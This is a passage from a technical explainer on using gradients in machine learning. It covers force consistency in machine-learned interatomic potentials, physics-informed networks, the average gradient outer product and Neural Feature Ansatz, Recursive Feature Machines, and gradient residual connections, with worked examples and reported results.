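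*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) also reports drift in direct models, even though they had the best scores on several benchmarks at the time. According to *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026), the resulting instability limits direct models to simulations too short for realistic uses.

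A low force error doesn't show that a model's forces match its energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) constructed two models of a pair of atoms with identical forces, and therefore identical force errors. Only one model's forces matched its own energy, and the two scored 1.00 and 0.43 on a test of this consistency.

A model that gets forces by differentiating its energy can still fail to conserve energy if that energy isn't smooth. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested models that connect each atom to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. When an atom moves, its list of neighbours can change abruptly, which makes the energy jump. One such model failed to conserve energy over 100 picoseconds even though it differentiated its energy, while a version with a smooth neighbour list conserved it.

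The case against direct forces is weaker for some uses. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) points out that direct models can be constrained to make their forces consistent with an energy, and that simulations with a thermostat need other tests besides energy conservation. *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data from the system of interest cut force errors by a factor of ten and largely removed the differences between the two kinds of model. But its results cover atomistic and structural properties, which a slow energy drift might not affect much. *Orb-v3* (2025) includes both kinds, so users can choose.

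For most simulations, combining the two methods seems better than choosing one. Bigi and colleagues first trained a model to predict forces directly, which is fast, and then fine-tuned it to compute them by differentiating its predicted energy. *UMA* (2025), a family of models for many kinds of atomic system, is trained in the same two stages. If a model keeps both outputs, a simulation can also use the direct forces and correct them with differentiated forces every eighth step. For water, this took about 20% longer than using direct forces alone, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a model that used only differentiated forces.

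Some properties of materials depend on the second derivative of the energy, which measures how quickly the forces change as atoms move. *PFT* (2026) fine-tunes models on these second derivatives. Across several models, those with lower second-derivative error also tended to predict more accurately how well a material conducts heat. The fine-tuning didn't improve results on Matbench Discovery, which depend mostly on the energy itself.

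### When only the equation is known

Physics-informed neural networks apply to problems where neither the values nor the slopes are available in advance, but an equation relates them. For example, radioactive decay follows u′ = −u in suitable units, and the amount at time 0 is 1. A network u(x), with time x as its input, can learn the solution by minimising

(u(0) − 1)² + the average of (u′(x) + u(x))² over a set of chosen times.

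The second term measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation, and can be computed without data. The target for the slope is −u(x), which changes as the network learns. Fitting the slope to this target requires double backpropagation, and an equation with second derivatives requires another round of differentiation.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a correct solution. The function u = 0 also satisfies the decay equation, so a network could start at 1 with a slope of −1, fall to zero before the next chosen time and stay there. If the chosen times are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the network's loss is zero, although the true value at time 1 is 0.37. More points make this failure less likely, but they take more computation.

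Training can also fail because of how the equation term weighs different errors. Fine ripples have steep slopes, so an equation about slopes penalises a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 100 about as much as one of height 1 and frequency 1, and second derivatives make the imbalance worse. Krishnapriyan and colleagues (2021) found that physics-informed networks could learn how a slow current carries a substance along, but failed when the current was faster. The networks were large enough to represent the solution, but the loss was hard to minimise. Starting with a slow current and gradually speeding it up during training greatly reduced the error.

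## Building features from input gradients

A penalty or a target slope changes a model's features, the combinations of inputs its predictions depend on, only indirectly, through the training objective. Researchers can also build features directly from gradients by combining the score gradients of many examples into one matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Researchers have made three separate claims about this matrix: it describes the features a network has learned, it causes the network to learn them, and an algorithm can use it to learn features. The causal claim has the weakest evidence.

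### The average gradient outer product

Multiplying a score gradient, written as a column, by the same gradient written as a row gives a square matrix, its outer product. The AGOP is the average of these matrices over n examples:

AGOP = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

Here is the calculation for the small network at three inputs.

| Input | Score gradient | Outer product, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (4, 2), (2, 1) |
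| (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (9, 0), (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | (1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (4.67, 0.33), (0.33, 0.67) |

Each diagonal entry of the AGOP is the mean squared gradient for one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry is the mean product of two coordinates' gradients. The diagonal entries sum to 5.33, the mean squared length of the score gradient, so the AGOP divides the network's sensitivity to random noise among directions.

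For a direction v of length 1, vᵀ · AGOP · v is the average squared rate at which the output changes along v. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, note that this average is largest when v is the leading eigenvector. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. In the example, the leading eigenvector is about (0.997, 0.083), and the average along it equals its eigenvalue, 4.69. The average along the second coordinate is 0.67, so on these inputs the network responds mostly to the first coordinate.

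The second coordinate's gradients of 1 and −1 cancel in the average gradient, (2, 0), so that coordinate wrongly appears to have no effect. The AGOP avoids this by multiplying each gradient by itself before averaging.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

When a layer's input changes by Δ, the values it computes before the activation function change by WΔ. The squared length of that change is ΔᵀWᵀWΔ, so the matrix WᵀW measures how strongly the layer passes on each direction. The AGOP measures how strongly the network's output responds to each direction. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the two are proportional in trained networks. This is the Neural Feature Ansatz, where "ansatz" means an educated guess about the form of an answer. Later versions allow a power s:

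WᵀW ∝ AGOPˢ.

Raising the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. For a hidden layer, the AGOP uses gradients with respect to that layer's input.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the entries of WᵀW and those of the AGOP was above 0.85. On four tasks from CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 for detecting neckties to 0.998 for detecting smiles.

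In the tabular experiments, the first layer started near zero, and each layer's starting weights were subtracted before WᵀW was computed. The correlations are therefore for the change in the weights during training, and could be lower for the complete weights.

The diagonal of the AGOP has one entry per pixel, so it can be used as a saliency map for a whole dataset. For a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, this map unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the map by editing the test images. Giving every face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region marked by the AGOP lowered it by 27.22 points. The network evidently relied on the eyes, perhaps because many people who wear lipstick also wear eye make-up. This test gives better evidence that the AGOP describes what a network uses than a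 correlation between matrices does.

Some of the correlation comes from the algebra. The score gradient is Wᵀδ, where δ is the error signal from a backward pass that starts at the output. If Q is the average of δδᵀ over the data, then

AGOP = WᵀQW.

The weights therefore appear on both sides of the ansatz. If Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW even in an untrained network. One of the theorems Radhakrishnan and colleagues use to support the ansatz describes a case like this, averaging over random later layers of unlimited width. The theorem holds for any first layer, so it isn't evidence that training produced the match.

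They also prove the ansatz for some trained networks. In the simplest case, there is one training example x, only the first layer learns, and its weights start at zero. Each row of W then stays a multiple of x, so both WᵀW and the AGOP are multiples of xxᵀ. With several examples, the error signals differ between examples, and this argument fails after the first update.

### A condition that converged weights must satisfy

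Boix-Adsera and colleagues wanted a formula that follows from how training works. Suppose the objective is the average loss plus weight decay, (λ/2)‖W‖². Once training has converged, the gradient of this objective with respect to W is zero. With hᵢ for the layer's input on example i and δᵢ for its error signal, now computed from the loss, this means

λW + (1/n) · Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

As in the first section, multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns each δᵢ into a loss gradient, here ∇ₕℓᵢ, taken at the layer's input. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT):

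WᵀW = −(1/nλ) · Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ.

A model with a single weight and output wx is enough to check the formula. With one example x = 1, a target of 1, half squared error and weight decay λ = 0.25, the objective is lowest at w = 0.8. The error there is −0.2, so the gradient of the loss with respect to x is −0.2 · 0.8 = −0.16. The right-hand side of the formula is then 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which equals w². The gradient is not zero because weight decay stops the model from fitting the target exactly.

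The AGOP uses score gradients and no labels, while FACT multiplies each loss gradient by the layer's input. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that FACT generally matched WᵀW more closely than the AGOP did at convergence. But FACT's correlation with WᵀW was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the theorem explains little about how features develop. It also doesn't identify good features, since a layer whose weights are all zero satisfies the formula too.

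### Where the ansatz holds and where it fails

In deep networks without activation functions, the ansatz can hold exactly, with a power that depends on the depth. Tansley and colleagues prove that the power is s = 1/L for L layers if training takes infinitely small steps and adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that WₗWₗᵀ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀWₗ₊₁. For example, if each of three layers multiplies its input by 2, the output has a slope of 8 and the AGOP is 64. The first layer's WᵀW is 4, the cube root of 64. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay gradually balances them, and the two sides of the ansatz converge.

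In an experiment with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP to the power 1/5 rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. (The cosine treats each matrix as a list of numbers.) Since the similarity was already 0.915 before training, a value of 0.9 doesn't show much. Even for the small network, whose weights don't come from training, the cosine between W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP in the table is 0.84.

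With ReLU, the ansatz can fail even when the network computes exactly the right function. Tansley and colleagues consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

with inputs spread evenly over the four combinations of signs. One hidden unit for each input computes this function, so W and WᵀW are both the identity matrix. The score gradients are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which give an AGOP with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). This matrix has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power makes them equal, as the identity matrix would require.

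Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero leaves every prediction unchanged. But WᵀW now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is four times the AGOP, so the ansatz holds. Whether it holds can thus depend on weights that don't affect the output. Weight decay would normally shrink such weights to zero, so in this example it would make the ansatz fail again.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure with four inputs and the target

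y = 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

Nearly every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP mostly reflects the first two inputs. To fit the few other inputs, the network must also learn the product x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, so most of the weight goes to the last two inputs. In a trained network with ten hidden units and a squaring activation function, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the AGOP. Real datasets are rarely this unbalanced, but the example shows that the AGOP and WᵀW can differ because the AGOP depends on how often each kind of input occurs, while the weights must also fit the rare ones.

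*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) studies the weaker condition that WᵀW and the AGOP share a set of eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. The ReLU example satisfies it, because every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix. Nyström traces any mismatch to four sources inside the network, which can reinforce or cancel one another. In the interior layers of deeper networks, two of them largely cancelled. One source, which depends on how the activation functions interact with the weights, didn't shrink even when training cut the error about a thousandfold. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale, and that training doesn't always produce it.

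Accurate predictions and an accurate AGOP don't guarantee each other. Tansley and colleagues point out that adding a large constant to the correct function makes its predictions badly wrong without changing its AGOP. A model that misses a small but steep ripple in the target can also be very accurate and have a completely different AGOP from the target's.

### Whether the gradients cause the features

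Radhakrishnan and colleagues present the ansatz as the mechanism by which networks learn features. But ordinary training updates the weights without ever computing the AGOP, and the input gradients change as a result. Since the AGOP is WᵀQW, it could match WᵀW without influencing training.

One experiment followed a network as it learned to tell airplanes from trucks using 553 images, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network soon reached nearly 100% training accuracy and about 80% test accuracy. With further training, test accuracy rose to 99.38% as the AGOP and the first-layer weights came to emphasise the star. The gradients and the weights changed together, but this would also happen if the weights changed first.

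A better test of causation would alter the AGOP during training without otherwise changing the update, then check whether the features changed too. This is hard in an ordinary network, where changing the gradients means changing the weights or the error signals, but much easier in an algorithm that computes its features from the AGOP.

### Recursive Feature Machines

Kernel models have no features to learn in their usual form. A kernel K(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts with a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples:

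f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x).

For squared error, solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients αᵢ. But an ordinary kernel gives a difference in an irrelevant input as much weight as one in a relevant input.

The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) of Radhakrishnan and colleagues adds a feature matrix M to the kernel:

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))),

where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm goes:

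1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distances.
2. Fit the coefficients αᵢ to the training data.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted model on the training inputs.
4. Replace M with the AGOP, or with a power of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.

The labels affect M only through the fitted model's input gradients. Computing these gradients doesn't require weight gradients or backpropagation, because the kernel's derivative has a simple formula.

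If a kernel model had the AGOP from the small network's table, points one unit apart along the first coordinate would be √4.67 = 2.16 apart in the new distance, and points one unit apart along the second would be 0.82 apart. Differences in the first coordinate would count 2.6 times as much. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) gives s = 1/2 as the usual power, which would reduce this ratio to 1.6.

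*xRFM* (2025) describes the procedure as a form of "supervised" principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, while an RFM finds the directions in which the predictions vary most.

A poor first fit could make the algorithm permanently discard a useful direction. If M gives a direction exactly zero weight, the next model can't respond to it, so that model's gradient along the direction is zero and M's weight for it stays zero. The first model's gradients therefore need to be informative, even if its predictions aren't yet accurate.

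Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, prove that the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a kernel model can find the relevant directions with fewer examples than the model needs to predict accurately. Their result covers polynomial functions of a few unknown combinations of many inputs, where each input is 1 or −1. For example, take 100 such inputs, let z be their sum divided by 10, and let the target be z + z³. Ignoring constant factors, an ordinary kernel model needs about 100³, or a million, examples to predict this function accurately. The AGOP can find the direction that defines z with a number closer to 100^1.5, or a thousand, because the linear part of the target is enough to reveal it. A second model can then learn the function from z alone.

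This saving is possible only if a simpler part of the function contains all the relevant directions. The proof also assumes that no single input dominates those directions, and it covers only one round of the algorithm. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RFMs identified the right directions well before their predictions became accurate, and further rounds improved the predictions.

The table gives average test accuracy on a standard collection of tabular datasets. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 121 of the datasets, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues later used 120 to compare the AGOP with an update based on FACT.

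| Method | 121 datasets | 120 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RFM with the AGOP | 85.37% | 85.10% |
| RFM with FACT | – | 85.22% |
| Same kernel, no feature learning | 83.76% | 83.71% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | – |
| Neural network | 79.37% | – |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison. The RFMs took 40 minutes to train on all the datasets, compared with five hours for the neural networks. Most of the RFM's six-point lead over the neural network came from the kernel, which was 4.4 points ahead without any feature learning. Learning features from the AGOP added the other 1.6 points.

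The 0.12-point difference between the AGOP and FACT is too small to favour either. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that, for a common class of kernels, both matrices are sums of the same terms with different weights. When they trained an RFM on addition modulo 61, the two sets of weights were almost proportional. Both updates reached 100% test accuracy on this task but learned different feature matrices. An RFM's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the AGOP is useful for learning features, but it doesn't confirm that neural networks obey the ansatz.

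In RFMs, input gradients cause the model to learn features, whereas causal evidence for this is missing for ordinary networks. On the airplanes and trucks with stars, an RFM had 100% training accuracy from the first round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over later rounds. The data and the fitting procedure stayed the same and only M changed, so the improvement came from the changes in M.

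*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still describes recursive feature machines (RFMs) as state of the art for certain tasks, such as prediction on tabular data. Other tasks may need a modified algorithm, such as the one *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. A single feature matrix applies the same reweighting to every input and corresponds only to the first layer of a network, so success on tabular data doesn't imply that RFMs could replace deep networks for images or text.

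### Feeding gradients into the forward pass

Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Residual Connections*, use gradients as features inside a neural network. Many deep networks have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. For a block F with equally many inputs and outputs, Pan and colleagues replace part of the added input with a gradient:

F(x) + (1 − a)x + a · g/‖g‖.

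Here g is the gradient of the sum of the block's outputs with respect to the block's input, and a is a learned number between 0 and 1. The network needs g both during training and whenever it makes a prediction.

For example, the block could be the small network's first layer, including its ReLU. For the input (1, 2), it outputs (0, 2). Only the second unit is active, so g is that unit's weights, (1, 0.5), and dividing g by its length gives (0.89, 0.45). With a = 0.5, the next layer would receive (0, 2) + 0.5·(1, 2) + 0.5·(0.89, 0.45) = (0.95, 3.22).

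The method is meant for functions that change rapidly. For example, sin(7x) is zero at both x = 0 and x = π/7 (about 0.45), but its slopes there are 7 and −7, so the slope can distinguish these nearby points when the value can't. Pan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for functions dominated by a narrow band of high frequencies. Their proof concerns the gradient of the function to be learned, but the network has only the gradients of its own blocks, which may be uninformative early in training.

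Pan and colleagues first fitted noisy samples from a sum of sine waves, using networks with three hidden layers and 30 runs per setting. With 16 units per layer, the networks with gradient connections had clearly lower test error than an ordinary network or one with standard residual connections. The advantage over the ordinary network shrank as the layers grew to 64 units. During training, they treated g as a constant, which avoids double backpropagation. Differentiating through g as well gave slightly better results, but they rejected this because it requires more computation and risks instability.

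The next test was super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp image from a smaller one. Adding gradient connections to a simplified version of a standard network improved its score on all five test sets by 0.10 to 0.25 decibels. A gain of 0.25 decibels means about 6% less squared error. Each update took 23.7 milliseconds instead of 10.5. The modified network also scored higher than a standard one with more than twice as many weights, but a fairer comparison would give both the same computing time.

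The gains were less consistent with other architectures. In the larger network, the improvement on Urban100, a test set of city scenes, was only 0.06 decibels, and the best setting started with 5% of the weight on the gradient. A third architecture, SRResNet, showed no significant benefit from the same change. Letting the connection strengths vary from image to image lowered SRResNet's Urban100 score from 28.67 to 27.58, and adding gradients raised it only to 28.27.

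Gradient connections made no significant difference on image classification with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or on labelling the objects in photographs pixel by pixel. Pan and colleagues think this is because a photograph's category rarely depends on rapid changes in the function, so the extra information does little to help the network.
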